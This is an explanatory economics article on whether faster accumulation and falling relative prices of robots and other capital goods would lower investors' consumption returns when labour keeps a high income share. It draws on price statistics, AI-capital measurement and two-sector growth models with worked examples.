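# Falling prices of robots and capital goods, and the return on capital when labour's share is high

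## The claim about returns, and the terms it needs

The return on capital is what the owner of machines, buildings or other productive assets gains over a period, relative to what those assets were worth at the start. Part of the gain is income from using the asset or renting it out. The rest is the change in the asset's price, which can be negative. Economists have long asked how this return changes as capital accumulates, and advances in artificial intelligence and robotics raise a new possibility. If machines can build more machines without human help, their number could grow faster than ever before, while the price of each falls just as fast relative to things that machines do not multiply, such as an evening at the ballet. An owner could then have many more machines each year but be able to buy little more with them.

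The question came up in this form in a conversation that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 4 June 2026. His guests were Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago, and Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) They were discussing whether very rich people will keep reinvesting indefinitely, in which case the wealth of machine owners would outgrow everyone else's. Imas had doubts, because once people have as much as they want of what machines provide, additional machines earn less, and the rich have less reason to invest and more reason to spend. He then said that in any scenario where human work keeps a high share of income, "the returns to capital are going to be lower".

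Patel objected that low returns seem to require slow growth, because in an explosively growing economy something must be earning a great deal, and investors can put money into it. Trammell answered "yes and no". The stock of capital goods could grow quickly while their price, measured in consumption goods, fell even faster. Suppose one robot today can become 100 robots by next year. The return measured in robots is enormous. But the number of ballerinas has not changed, and audiences enjoy a performance as much as before, while one more robot among so many may be worth very little. If the price of a robot in ballet tickets falls by more than 99 per cent over the year, the 100 robots together buy fewer tickets than the single robot did. Trammell attributed this to "investment-specific technical change", which is progress that makes capital goods cheaper to produce relative to consumption goods.

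The economist Tyler Cowen shares Patel's instinct. He has predicted that an AI boom will raise inflation-adjusted interest rates for a considerable time, because firms will want to spend heavily on equipment and the productivity of capital is a major influence on those rates. Nicholas Decker argued the other side in a passage included in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Growth can mean more units of the same things, or it can mean better and new things. If a dollar will buy far better goods in future, people have a reason to save more today, and interest rates could fall. Decker's argument depends on how much people want to save and Trammell's on the price of machines, but both imply that the growth rate alone does not determine what investors earn.

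Imas's claim is conditional on a high labour share, which neither guest forecast. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell concludes that people's preference for humans in roles such as performing will probably slow the decline of labour's share without reversing it. Imas added that the value of the extra robots need not fall in this way if they are new kinds of robots with new uses.

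An investor who correctly forecasts rapid growth in machines still doesn't know whether owning them will be profitable. Later in the conversation with Patel, Trammell observed that very high interest rates and fast-falling prices for machine-made goods are two forms of the same thing, and that in either case a little saving now would buy a lot of consumption next year. How much this helps savers depends on what they are saving for. It would help a pensioner who wants a robot-built house much more than one who wants a human nurse.

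Forecasts of inequality depend on the same point. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel that revisits the economist Thomas Piketty's work on wealth, argues that once machines can truly replace workers, accumulating capital will no longer push returns down and wages up, so without strong redistribution nearly everything will end up with those who start richest and save most. The essay puts the US Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything), at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If capital took all income and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become about as unequal as wealth is now. The forecast of still greater concentration relies on compounding, which low returns in terms of consumption would weaken. In the scenarios of *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative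 AI* (2026), inequality eventually declines towards its earlier level if AI remains a tool that depends on scarce human thinking, because AI's share of income fades. If human thinking stops being essential, the human part of the economy shrinks towards a negligible share.

### Capital goods, rent and depreciation

A capital good is a durable thing that people use to produce other things. In a barber's shop, the chair and scissors are capital goods, and the haircut is a consumption good, a term that includes services. The category depends on use, so an oven is a capital good in a bakery but a consumption good in a family kitchen. Flour is not a capital good in either place, because baking uses it up. People also call money and shares "capital", but here the word means only capital goods.

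Trammell calls a consumption good human-intrinsic if people value it partly because a person provides it, and gives ballet as an example. Imas thinks ballet is a misleading example and prefers the term "relational sector". This would include a medical practice where software handles the paperwork and a doctor still delivers the diagnosis, provided patients will pay extra to hear it from a doctor. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that such goods take a growing share of spending as people get richer.

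Rent, or the rental price, is what a user pays to have a machine for one period, like the daily charge for a hired van. A firm that owns its van gives up the hire charge it could have collected, so economists treat it as renting the van from itself. The purchase price, by contrast, buys all the van's future use. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, the economist Brian Albrecht stresses that the rent a firm will pay depends on the value the machine adds. A chip may be as physically productive as before and still bring in less, because customers will pay less for the trillionth semiconductor.

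Depreciation is the loss of a capital good's value over time, through physical wear or obsolescence. A machine that still works perfectly can become obsolete when a better or cheaper model comes out. For the most advanced AI hardware, Albrecht suggests physical wear of perhaps 5 per cent a year and another 20 to 30 per cent from obsolescence. These figures are rough illustrations, but Trammell and Patel cite a similar estimate of 30 per cent a year for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems. The old rule of thumb for capital in general was 5 to 10 per cent a year.

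In Trammell's argument, robot prices fall mostly because robots become obsolete, which complicates the claim about returns. To break even, an owner needs a rent that covers the interest on the money tied up, the wear, and the fall in the machine's price. An expected price fall therefore does not ruin the owner by itself. Someone who expects a robot to lose most of its value by next year will still buy it if this year's rent makes up the loss. It is harder to say whether rents could be that high in a world full of robots.

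### Labour's share and capital's share

The labour share is the fraction of income paid for human work, and the capital share is the rest. If a bakery has £100 left after paying for flour and power, and it pays £60 to the bakers and £40 to the owner of the ovens and premises, the labour share is 60 per cent. Patel gave about the same figure for the whole economy over several centuries.

Recent American figures are lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which defines the labour share as the percentage of output that goes to workers, reported a record low in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). A different measure, pay and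 benefits as a fraction of gross domestic income, has dropped below half, as the Main Street Independent reported in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Imas warned in the June conversation that accounting rules have changed a good deal over the decades, and cited research that finds no fall when the method is held constant. Even so, a labour share that stays high through full automation would run against the downward trend in the published US series.

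Wages can rise while labour's share falls. If the bakery's income doubles to £200 and the wage bill rises to £80, the bakers are a third better off, although their share has dropped to 40 per cent. The capital share also differs from the return on capital. If an owner doubles the number of ovens and still collects £40, each oven earns half as much as before. The larger the capital share, the more it matters who owns the capital. Trammell and Patel note that two firms grow 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, but that this has very little effect on income inequality because carrots bring in so little of the nation's income.

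### Marginal utility and the elasticity of substitution

Marginal utility is the extra satisfaction that one more unit of something gives. On a hot day, the first glass of water has high marginal utility and the tenth has almost none. Prices depend on the value of the last unit more than on how useful the good is as a whole, which is why water is cheap in wet countries. Trammell and Patel use the example of a desert to show how this can hurt owners. A few people own all the oases and live well by selling water. Each can earn more by digging another oasis, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by a larger factor than the quantity has grown, and their combined income goes down. In Imas's scenario, the same thing happens with robots.

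The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly people shift from one thing to another when relative prices change. It is practically zero for left and right shoes, because people need one of each whatever the prices, and high for two brands of butter. In Albrecht's example, wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment relative to labour. Those firms are very responsive, with an elasticity of about 2.

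When an input becomes cheaper, its share of income falls if the elasticity of substitution is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Suppose the rent on robots halves relative to wages. If firms respond by using 50 per cent more robots per worker, spending on robots falls to three quarters of what it was relative to spending on labour. The elasticity is then below 1, and the robots' share of income falls. If firms use three times as many robots per worker, the elasticity is above 1 and the robots' share rises. Most historical estimates for capital and labour are below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result very robust for the United States, but they expect advanced AI to raise the elasticity above 1.

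Consumers also substitute between machine-made goods and goods that people provide, and Imas's scenario depends on this second elasticity. Robots could replace every worker in robot factories while audiences still refused to accept robots on stage. Substitution would then be easy in production and hard in consumption, and we could not predict how audiences will behave from evidence about factories.

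### The real interest rate, and what "returns collapse" can mean

The real interest rate is the interest rate adjusted for changes in prices. A lender who earns 5 per cent while prices rise by 3 per cent can buy about 2 per cent more at the end of the year. The change in prices is measured on a chosen basket of goods, and the choice of basket hardly matters when most prices move together.

When prices change at different rates, the real return on a loan depends on what the lender wants to buy. A loan of $100 might pay back $105 after a year in which the price of a ballet ticket rises from $50 to $55 and the price of a household robot falls from $100 to $10. A lender who wants ballet tickets gave up two and gets back slightly less than the price of two, so the real return is negative. A lender who wants robots gave up one and can now buy ten, a real return of more than 900 per cent. When Patel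 and his guests discussed whether interest rates would be 30 per cent, Trammell answered that it depends on what one means by the real interest rate.

The claim that returns on capital "collapse" is ambiguous for similar reasons. It can mean that the rent on a single machine falls, that existing machines lose their resale value, that capital's share of income shrinks, or that a sum invested for a year buys little more at the end than it would have at the start. These need not happen together. If each robot earns a tenth of last year's rent but an owner has twenty times as many robots, the owner's rental income doubles. A crash in robot prices hurts existing owners, but later buyers pay the low price and may earn an ordinary return. Imas was talking about the incentive to invest instead of spending, and for a person who wants ballet tickets, that incentive depends on how many tickets a sum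 invested today will buy later.

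## The price of capital goods relative to consumption goods

The relative price of capital is the price of a quality-adjusted unit of capital goods divided by the price of consumption goods. If a robot sells for $20,000 and a basket of consumption goods costs $100, the robot's relative price is 200 baskets. If an equivalent robot is worth 150 baskets a year later, its relative price has fallen by a quarter. DiCecio, in *Relative Price of Investment Goods*, divides a US price index for investment by one for consumption and sets the ratio at 1 in 2017. At the end of 2024 the ratio was 0.876, so a unit of investment goods exchanged for about 12 per cent less consumption than in 2017.

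A robot's sticker price, the dollar amount on the invoice, can move in the opposite direction from its relative price. Suppose the sticker price rises to $21,000 while the price of the consumption basket rises to $120. The robot is now worth 175 baskets, down from 200, so its relative price has fallen by 12.5 per cent. The rental price also has to cover interest and depreciation, so it can rise while the purchase price falls.

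These all differ from the price of getting a task done. A firm that installs better software on an old server may get twice as many documents translated for the same spending on hardware. The price of a translation has then halved, even though the price of servers hasn't changed.

Trammell attributed the fall in robot prices to investment-specific technical change, or progress in making capital goods. Eden and Gaggl (2019), in *Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share*, define it with an equation in which an economy can turn one unit of output into A units of new capital goods. If competition keeps price equal to cost, a capital good costs p = 1/A units of output, so p halves when A doubles. New and old machines are perfect substitutes in this model, so existing machines lose half their value too. The link between price and technology depends on competition. In a shortage, manufacturers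 can charge far more than their costs, and machines become more expensive even though the technology for making them is no worse.

### Adjusting for quality

Suppose a firm pays $10,000 for a server that completes 1,000 jobs an hour, and a year later the same $10,000 buys a server that completes 2,000. The price of capacity has dropped from $10 to $5 per hourly job, so a quality-adjusted index falls by 50 per cent. If the new server cost $12,000 and completed 3,000 jobs an hour, the quality-adjusted price would fall by 60 per cent even though the sticker price rose by 20 per cent.

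Statisticians usually make this correction in one of two ways. They follow the price of an unchanged model from month to month, or they estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as speed or memory, and subtract the value of the improvements. The second method is called hedonic adjustment.

Both methods can miss a lot. Rachel and Smith (2015), in *Secular drivers of the global real interest rate*, cite Federal Reserve research which found that official statistics missed the abilities of newer processors, and that quality-adjusted microprocessor prices were still falling by around 30 per cent a year. Sometimes statisticians don't adjust for quality at all. In the US consumer spending index, the price of computer software and accessories rose by 14.5 per cent in the year to May 2026, the most since the series began in 1977. O'Trakoun (2026) points out in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*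 that the index does not adjust software for quality, so some of the increase may be payment for new AI features.

### The long record

The relative price of capital goods has not fallen steadily over the long run. Eichengreen (2015), in *Secular Stagnation*, built a US series from Simon Kuznets's historical estimates and the national accounts, which begin in 1929. The relative price of investment goods rose for some long periods and fell for others, with a sharp drop in recent decades. That drop began around 1980, or around 1950 if one treats the 1970s as an interruption because oil was expensive then and investment goods take a lot of energy to make.

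These figures do not account for improvements in the quality of machines. An earlier series by the economist Robert Gordon, which adjusts for quality and runs to 1983, shows a much steeper post-war fall. Eichengreen extended that series by two decades by assuming that the gap between adjusted and unadjusted prices followed its earlier pattern, without measuring the quality of the later machines.

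Rachel and Smith's often-used figure for the fall in the relative price of capital goods, 30 per cent since the 1980s, comes from Eichengreen's chart for 11 advanced countries. They used it to explain part of the decline in interest rates. The figure may well understate how much cheaper capital became, because it leaves out Gordon's kind of correction for quality. The International Monetary Fund studied advanced economies since 1980 and found that the relative price levelled off in the early 2000s.

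Prices of different capital goods have followed very different paths. Between 1929 and 2024, the price of American output as a whole rose about 14-fold, according to DBnomics' *Implicit Price Deflators for Gross Domestic Product*. Equipment prices rose only 4.3-fold, according to FRED's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Equipment*, which reproduces figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. (FRED is the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.) Equipment thus became about 70 per cent cheaper relative to output. But the price of general industrial machinery, a category that includes equipment for moving materials, rose 25-fold, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment in equipment and software*, making it about 75 per cent more expensive relative to output. Unless statisticians overlooked a great deal of improvement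 in this machinery, most of the long fall in equipment prices relative to output came from other types of equipment.

Much of the fall in the relative price of capital goods happened in computers. The BEA's computer price index, in FRED's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* tables, fell every year from 1960 to 2013. It fell more than 20 per cent a year from 1996 to 1999, so a given amount of computing in 1999 cost about a third of what it had cost in 1995. Over all 54 years, the index fell by a factor of roughly 8,000. It has hardly changed since 2014, and in 2025 it was 103.7 in FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, slightly higher than its 2017 level of 100.

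Computers have probably kept improving since around 2014, even though the BEA index has been flat. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) plots leading graphics processors by release date and shows a steep fall in cost per unit of computing speed and per unit of memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data). The BEA index also covers ordinary office machines, which may have improved more slowly, but a flat index during a decade of such progress in chips suggests that official figures are missing some of it.

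### Why the average price of capital barely moved

Eden and Gaggl report the seemingly contradictory finding that the price of the capital stock relative to GDP has been roughly constant since the 1970s, both in the United States and in a world average. To find out why, they calculated price trends from 1980 to 2013 for 175 types of asset in the US accounts. Nearly all information and communications technology (ICT) became much cheaper. Industrial machinery and almost all other non-ICT business equipment did not, and the price of structures rose slightly.

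ICT barely exceeded 5 per cent of the value of all capital, while owner-occupied houses alone made up more than a fifth. Its share of new investment was larger, over 15 per cent from the 1990s, because computers need replacing often. By 2010 ICT was depreciating at about 21 per cent a year, against 3 per cent for structures.

These weights explain much of the disagreement. If ICT prices fall by 10 per cent in a year and other prices don't change, an index weighted by the existing stock of capital falls by 0.5 per cent, and one weighted by new purchases falls by 1.5 per cent. If other prices instead rise by 0.5 per cent, the first index barely changes, while the second still falls by about 1 per cent. Studies that find a falling price of capital usually use the price of new investment.

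The measured fall in the relative price of capital also depends on which price index is the denominator. GDP includes investment goods, so cheaper machines slightly lower the GDP price index. Suppose investment makes up a fifth of GDP, capital goods become 10 per cent cheaper and consumption prices do not change. The price of capital then falls by 10 per cent relative to consumption but by only about 8 per cent relative to GDP. Consumer prices in the United States rose faster than the GDP price index in the period that Eden and Gaggl studied. The consumption index is the right one for an investor who hopes to spend the proceeds on consumption.

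So both findings can be true. New computing equipment became much cheaper, while the average of all capital, including houses, kept its value relative to output. An owner of that average portfolio would have been little affected by the price falls that worry Trammell. If robots made up most of the capital stock, holding the average portfolio would not offer this protection. The international finding is weaker than the American one because the database Eden and Gaggl use applies US prices for ICT to every country.

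Even for the same country and the same kind of goods, the measured fall in relative prices can depend on the index used. By the end of 2024 the ratio in ALFRED's *Relative Price of Equipment* was 0.695, 30 per cent below its 2017 level. BEA figures show equipment prices rising by 13 per cent from 2017 to 2024 and the price of output by 25 per cent, a relative fall of only about 10 per cent. The different denominators cannot explain much of this gap. In 2023 DiCecio's *Equipment Deflator* edged down over the year, while the BEA's equipment index was 4 per cent higher than in 2022.

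### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Much of the equipment that AI depends on has recently become more expensive. O'Trakoun's figures show the largest annual increases in producer prices on record for both semiconductors (in data since 1984) and computers (in data since 1995). Import prices for computers and electronics fell by nearly 30 per cent between 2006 and 2019 but are now rising quickly, according to the blog Wolf Street's *Fuel for the 2nd Wave of Inflation* (2026). The sharpest increases are in memory chips, some of which will have gone up by as much as 400 per cent between 2024 and the end of 2026, according to Rugaber's *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (2026).

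| Goods (United States) | Price change | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | +26.0% | Year to April 2026 | O'Trakoun |
| Computers and peripheral equipment | +7.8% | Year to February 2026 | O'Trakoun |
| Imported computers and electronics | +8.0% | Year to mid-2026 | Wolf Street |
| Information-processing equipment | +7.6%, annual rate | First quarter of 2026 | FRED |
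| Industrial equipment | −1.4%, annual rate | Second quarter of 2026 | FRED |
| All business equipment | +4.2% | First quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | FRED |

Power equipment has also become more expensive. O'Trakoun found that prices of switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits, were rising at double-digit annual rates, close to the rates during the pandemic shortages. Prices of turbines and related machinery were also rising faster than their pre-pandemic average rate.

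Semiconductor prices rose 26 per cent, far more than general inflation, so their relative price has gone up. Prices of business equipment as a whole rose 4.2 per cent, close enough to general inflation that their relative price may hardly have changed.

The cause seems to be demand. Investment in data centres is likely to exceed $700 billion in 2026, and AP's *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers* (2026) attributes the higher prices of memory, processors and electricity to it. Soto and colleagues describe high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on, as an increasingly binding constraint. The Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70 per cent of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Each new generation of AI chips can still offer more computing per dollar than the one before, even while buyers pay more this year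 for the same components. But anyone who assumed in 2024 that capital goods always get cheaper would have been badly wrong about memory over the next two years. Prices could fall again if new factories catch up with demand.

There is much less evidence on robot prices. Official statistics include factory machinery in industrial equipment, a category that covers so many other machines that it is a poor guide to robots. Prices in that category rose at annual rates of 8.6 and 6.9 per cent in the last two quarters of 2025, were flat in early 2026 and then dipped. Quality is an especially serious problem for humanoid robots, because successive models differ in what they can do. A humanoid that sells for half of last year's price but can do only a quarter of the jobs has doubled in price per job. Falling sticker prices alone would therefore not show that robots are getting cheaper in the sense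 that matters for Trammell's argument.

### Measuring the price of AI capital

Many firms that use AI own none of the hardware. They pay a provider by the token, a chunk of text about three quarters of a word long, and don't see the purchase price of the equipment. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, preliminary draft, April 2026) treats AI capital as a bundle of software, data and computing hardware, and infers the fall in its price from what customers pay for its services.

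The inference depends on competition. If owners charge just enough to break even, and their required return and the depreciation rate stay constant, the service price falls at the same rate as the purchase price. These are strong assumptions for a market with few providers and scarce hardware.

In this framework, the relative price of AI capital falls by the sum of the rise in the price of what the user sells, the improvement in AI's capability and the fall in the posted price. If a law firm's fees rise by 2 per cent, capability improves by 10 per cent and token prices drop by 20 per cent, AI capital becomes roughly 32 per cent cheaper for that firm.

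To estimate the last two parts, Bontadini and colleagues collected 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026. For each model, they averaged the posted prices of input and output tokens, which gave $45 per million tokens for the first, OpenAI's GPT-4. They divided this average by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They left out two releases with unusual prices and gave less weight to six that were released at premium prices.

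On this measure, posted prices fell by 24.5 per cent a year and capability-adjusted prices by 38.5 per cent. The adjusted fall is faster than the fall in computer prices in any single year since 1960. Haskel (2026), one of the draft's four authors, compares the pace to that of hardware in the 1990s and 2000s. The estimates are very uncertain because there are so few releases. The 95 per cent interval for the adjusted figure is a fall of between 14 and 56 per cent a year, and the interval for posted prices includes a small rise.

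Measuring capability is a bigger difficulty, because a benchmark score has no natural unit like a server's jobs per hour. The method counts GPT-5 as about 1.75 times as much AI as GPT-4, based on the ratio of their benchmark scores, but a user might value GPT-5 ten times as much as GPT-4 or no more than GPT-4.

The estimated fall in the price of AI computing depends heavily on whether output is adjusted for quality. Korinek and McKelvey, in *Measuring the AI Economy*, make this adjustment using the price of reaching a fixed level of performance and the progress of algorithms. They estimate that in 2024 and 2025 US spending on AI computing grew by over 140 per cent a year, raw computing capacity by over 200 per cent and quality-adjusted AI output by over 2,000 per cent. Taken at face value, these rates imply that spending per unit of capacity fell by about a fifth each year, and spending per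 unit of quality-adjusted output by nearly nine tenths. Investors in data centres own the capacity, so the smaller fall is closer to the change in the price of their asset.

Bontadini and colleagues identify three errors in how existing statistics treat AI capital, one of which concerns cloud services. When a bank pays for AI by the token, national accounts usually record the payment as an intermediate input, like a bakery's flour, although in substance the bank is renting capital. As a result, AI's share of income looks too small in the industries that use it and too large among the providers, and the cost of AI capital to users looks too high. International accounting rules agreed in 2025 address this for some long-term contracts for dedicated hardware, but not for ordinary pay-per-use.

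Another error is failing to adjust prices for quality. According to one index, posted token prices understate the quality-adjusted fall by about 14 percentage points a year, and no official price index adjusts for this. The remaining error is misinterpreting industry-wide figures. A handful of companies make most of the investment in frontier AI, so these figures largely reflect those companies and may be a poor guide to the rest.

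Cheaper capital affects income shares only through the elasticity of substitution, and the two main studies here disagree about its size. Eden and Gaggl treat ICT as highly substitutable for labour, and attribute roughly 40 per cent of the decline in the US labour share to falling ICT prices. Bontadini and colleagues used data for nine industries in 12 countries between 1998 and 2019. Their preferred measure, the Morishima elasticity, captures how far firms shift from one input towards another when only one of the two prices changes. It was below 1 for every pair of inputs. When they simulated ICT prices falling by 10 per cent a year, ICT's share of costs dropped to zero within 30 years and labour's share rose. Their data predate the AI boom and exclude the software industry. They also warn that AI could change how firms combine tasks, which might push the elasticities above 1 and make labour's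 share fall instead.

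## How growth models handle a changing price of capital

The simplest growth models contain a single good, which people either consume or add to the capital stock, like a farmer who eats some of the corn and sows the rest. Output Y depends on capital K and labour L, and Y = C + I, where C is consumption and I is investment. Next year's capital is this year's capital, minus wear, plus I.

The equation Y = C + I fixes the relative price of capital at 1. If a unit of capital sold for more than a unit of consumption, producers would turn all their output into capital until the gap closed. If it sold for less, nobody would invest. As long as some investment takes place, an owner never gains or loses from a change in a machine's price. The return is the extra output from one more machine, minus wear, whether the owner measures it in machines or in consumption. If one robot could become 100 robots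 in a year, the owner could swap all 100 for 100 times as much consumption. Patel's objection, that explosive growth must mean high returns for somebody, is therefore true by construction in a one-good model.

A fixed price of capital is an acceptable approximation for the whole US capital stock, including houses, because its average price has roughly kept pace with the price of output. It is a poor approximation for equipment, which has become much cheaper. In *Accounting for Growth*, Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001) report that the price of new equipment fell by 4 per cent a year relative to consumption over the post-war period, and they point out that a one-good model cannot account for this fall.

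### Cheaper machines from better technology

Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, let the price fall by changing one line of the model, an approach that goes back to a 1960 paper by the economist Robert Solow. With only one kind of capital, their model looks like this:

Y = K^a L^(1−a)

Y = C + I

change in K = qI − δK

Here a is capital's share of income, between 0 and 1, and δ is the rate of physical wear. The new variable, q, is the number of units of capital that one unit of saving buys. A machine's price is therefore 1/q, as in Eden and Gaggl's equation, and it falls at rate z if q grows at rate z.

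Suppose that people save a constant fraction of output and the number of workers stays the same. If output grows at rate g, saving does too. Machines become cheaper at rate z, so each unit of saving buys more of them every year, and in steady growth the capital stock grows at g + z. Output grows at a times the growth rate of capital, where a is capital's share of income, so g = a(g + z). Output per worker therefore grows at az/(1−a) and capital at z/(1−a). If capital's share is 30 per cent and machines become 4 per cent cheaper each year, output per worker grows by 1.7 per cent a year and the number of machines by 5.7 per cent.

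An investor who gives up one unit of consumption gets q machines. Each earns a rent of aY/K, the extra output it produces, so the investment earns aqY/K. In steady growth, qY grows as fast as K, so aqY/K is constant. The rent on each machine falls by 4 per cent a year, but so does the cost of buying one. The investor also loses δ to wear and z to the falling price, which leaves a consumption return of aqY/K − δ − z. This is constant because δ and z are constant too.

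A steadily falling price therefore does not by itself lower returns, even when labour keeps 70 per cent of income for ever, and a faster fall can raise them. With wear of 10 per cent a year and a saving rate of 25 per cent, the return is 4.9 per cent when machine prices fall by 4 per cent a year and 9.1 per cent when they fall by 10 per cent. When machines lose value faster, the capital stock is worth less relative to output, so each unit of wealth invested in it earns more rent. These figures assume that investors know how fast prices will fall.

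Greenwood and colleagues concluded that cheaper and better capital goods accounted for most of post-war US growth. Fisher, in *The new view of growth and business cycles*, puts their figure at about 60 per cent of all productivity improvements. Greenwood and Jovanovic repeated the exercise with two kinds of capital. Equipment had 17 per cent of income and a price that fell by 4 per cent a year, while structures had 13 per cent of income and no such price fall. They attribute 63 per cent of growth to the falling price of equipment, which contributes about one percentage point a year. They attribute another 35 per cent to ordinary technical progress, which makes all production more efficient and contributes about half a point.

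This version of the model does not explain the slowdown in US productivity growth after 1973 well. When Greenwood and Jovanovic adjust equipment for quality, the capital stock grows faster than in conventional estimates, which makes the slowdown even harder to explain. They get a better fit by adding the time firms need to adopt new machines and learn to use them. In their simulation, progress in capital goods speeds up from 3.5 to 5 per cent a year, and labour productivity takes about thirty years to return to its old trend. Growth can therefore be disappointing for decades even when machine prices are falling faster.

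### When the elasticity of substitution is not 1

The exponents in K^a L^(1−a) imply an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of exactly 1, so labour's share stays the same however cheap machines become. A more general production function allows any elasticity e:

Y = [aK^((e−1)/e) + (1−a)L^((e−1)/e)]^(e/(e−1))

The table starts from an economy with one machine per worker, where a is one half, each worker supplies one unit of labour, and a machine costs five units of output. It compares three elasticities as the number of machines increases ninefold twice, with their price falling to a third each time. The rental yield is a machine's annual rent as a percentage of its price, before subtracting losses from wear and falling prices.

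| Machines per worker | Price of a machine | Labour share and rental yield, elasticity ½ | Labour share and rental yield, elasticity 1 | Labour share and rental yield, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 50%, 10% | 50%, 10% | 50%, 10% |
| 9 | 1.67 | 90%, 1.2% | 50%, 10% | 25%, 20% |
| 81 | 0.56 | 99%, 0.05% | 50%, 10% | 10%, 50% |

With an elasticity of ½, extra machines soon have too few workers to operate them. In this example, no number of machines can raise output per worker above two units, and almost all of that output goes to workers. If people kept saving the same fraction of income, the consumption return would fall below zero, because owners would collect almost no rent while their machines wore out and fell in price. Savers who foresaw this would buy fewer machines, and the return would settle at the rate needed to persuade people to postpone consumption when they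 expect no growth, perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. The number of machines would still rise, but more slowly than their price fell, so the total value of the capital stock would shrink.

With an elasticity of 2, machines can produce output without workers. The rent on a machine never drops below a quarter of a unit of output, however many machines there are. So as the purchase price falls towards zero, the yield rises without limit, growth accelerates and labour's share tends to zero. Wages still rise. At 81 machines per worker, labour's share is only a tenth, but the wage is 2.5 units, compared with just under 2 when the elasticity is ½.

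Imas's combination of a high labour share and low returns appears when the elasticity is below 1. At exactly 1, labour's share and investors' return both stay the same. But these examples use a single production function for all goods, including machines, so a labour shortage that limits output also limits the production of new machines. The capital stock can then keep growing only because q does, whereas robots that build robots would not be limited by labour.

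### Machines that make machines

Rebelo (1990), in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, gives capital goods and consumption goods separate production functions. In the capital sector, existing capital produces new capital without any other input, and each unit assigned to the task makes A new units a year. The consumption sector combines the remaining capital with something that people cannot accumulate, such as land. Felbermayr and Licandro (2003), in *The underestimated virtues of the two-sector AK model*, use labour as the fixed input, which makes the model a close match for the robot economy that Trammell described. ("AK" refers to the capital sector, where output is simply A times K.)

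Let a now stand for capital's share of income in the consumption sector alone. If the number of machines grows at rate g, consumption grows at only ag, because the workforce does not grow. A machine can either build A new machines or produce consumption goods, and competing owners switch between the two uses until both pay equally well. As the number of machines per worker rises, the extra consumption from one more machine falls at rate (1−a)g, so the price of a machine must fall at the same rate.

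The own rate of return, measured in machines, is constant at A − δ. The return measured in consumption goods is A − δ − (1−a)g, which is lower by the rate at which the price of machines falls. Rebelo derives this gap by comparing a loan of capital goods with a loan of consumption goods, since a lender could make either loan and must expect to do equally well from both.

Suppose that each year a machine can build a quarter of a new machine and 5 per cent of machines wear out, so the own return is 20 per cent. Households discount the future at 2 per cent a year, and each doubling of consumption gives them the same extra satisfaction. Felbermayr and Licandro's formulas then give the following steady growth paths for two economies that differ only in how much the consumption sector relies on machines.

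| | Capital's share in the consumption sector: 1/3 | Capital's share in the consumption sector: 1/9 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the number of machines | 18% a year | 18% a year |
| Growth in consumption | 6% | 2% |
| Fall in the relative price of machines | 12% | 16% |
| Own rate of return | 20% | 20% |
| Consumption return | 8% | 4% |
| Investment as a share of GDP | 79% | 56% |
| Labour's share of GDP | 14% | 39% |

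The second economy has the higher labour share and half the consumption return, although its machines multiply just as fast. This supports both Imas's claim and Trammell's answer to Patel. The lower return doesn't depend on a crash or a surprise, because the owners expect the price fall and accept it. But the return stays positive, because it equals the 2 per cent at which households discount the future plus the growth rate of consumption. It could fall below zero only if people expected their consumption to shrink. Trammell's example, in which 100 robots buy fewer ballet tickets than one robot did a year earlier, could not continue year after year in this model. Savers who expected such a loss would stop building robots and use the ones they had to produce consumption goods.

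Labour's share of GDP is also well below its share of income in the consumption sector, which is 89 per cent in the second economy, because most spending goes on new machines and no workers make them. If robots built all the robots and workers still earned 60 per cent of total income, the capital-goods sector would have to be much smaller than in either of these economies.

Households in the two economies accumulate machines at the same rate because of the way I have specified their preferences for this example's arithmetic.

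Felbermayr and Licandro show that a faster fall in machine prices can lead people to build machines either faster or more slowly. It lowers the consumption return, which makes saving less rewarding but also means that people must save more to reach a given standard of living later. If the second effect is stronger, people build machines faster.

The estimate that better capital goods produced about 60 per cent of US growth treats the whole fall in equipment prices as evidence of progress in making equipment. In the two-sector model, however, the price falls even though A never improves, because the marginal cost of consumption goods rises. Felbermayr and Licandro also show that a model in which producers learn by doing leads to the same equations. We therefore cannot tell from price data alone how much of the fall came from better technology and how much from accumulation.

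Endless growth in this model depends on what Rebelo calls a "core" of capital goods, which people can produce without using, directly or indirectly, anything they cannot accumulate. Rebelo counts human skills as capital along with machines, so this condition is easier to meet in the model than in an economy of robots alone. If robot factories need scarce land, minerals or human technicians, growth in the number of robots eventually slows.

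### GDP when relative prices move

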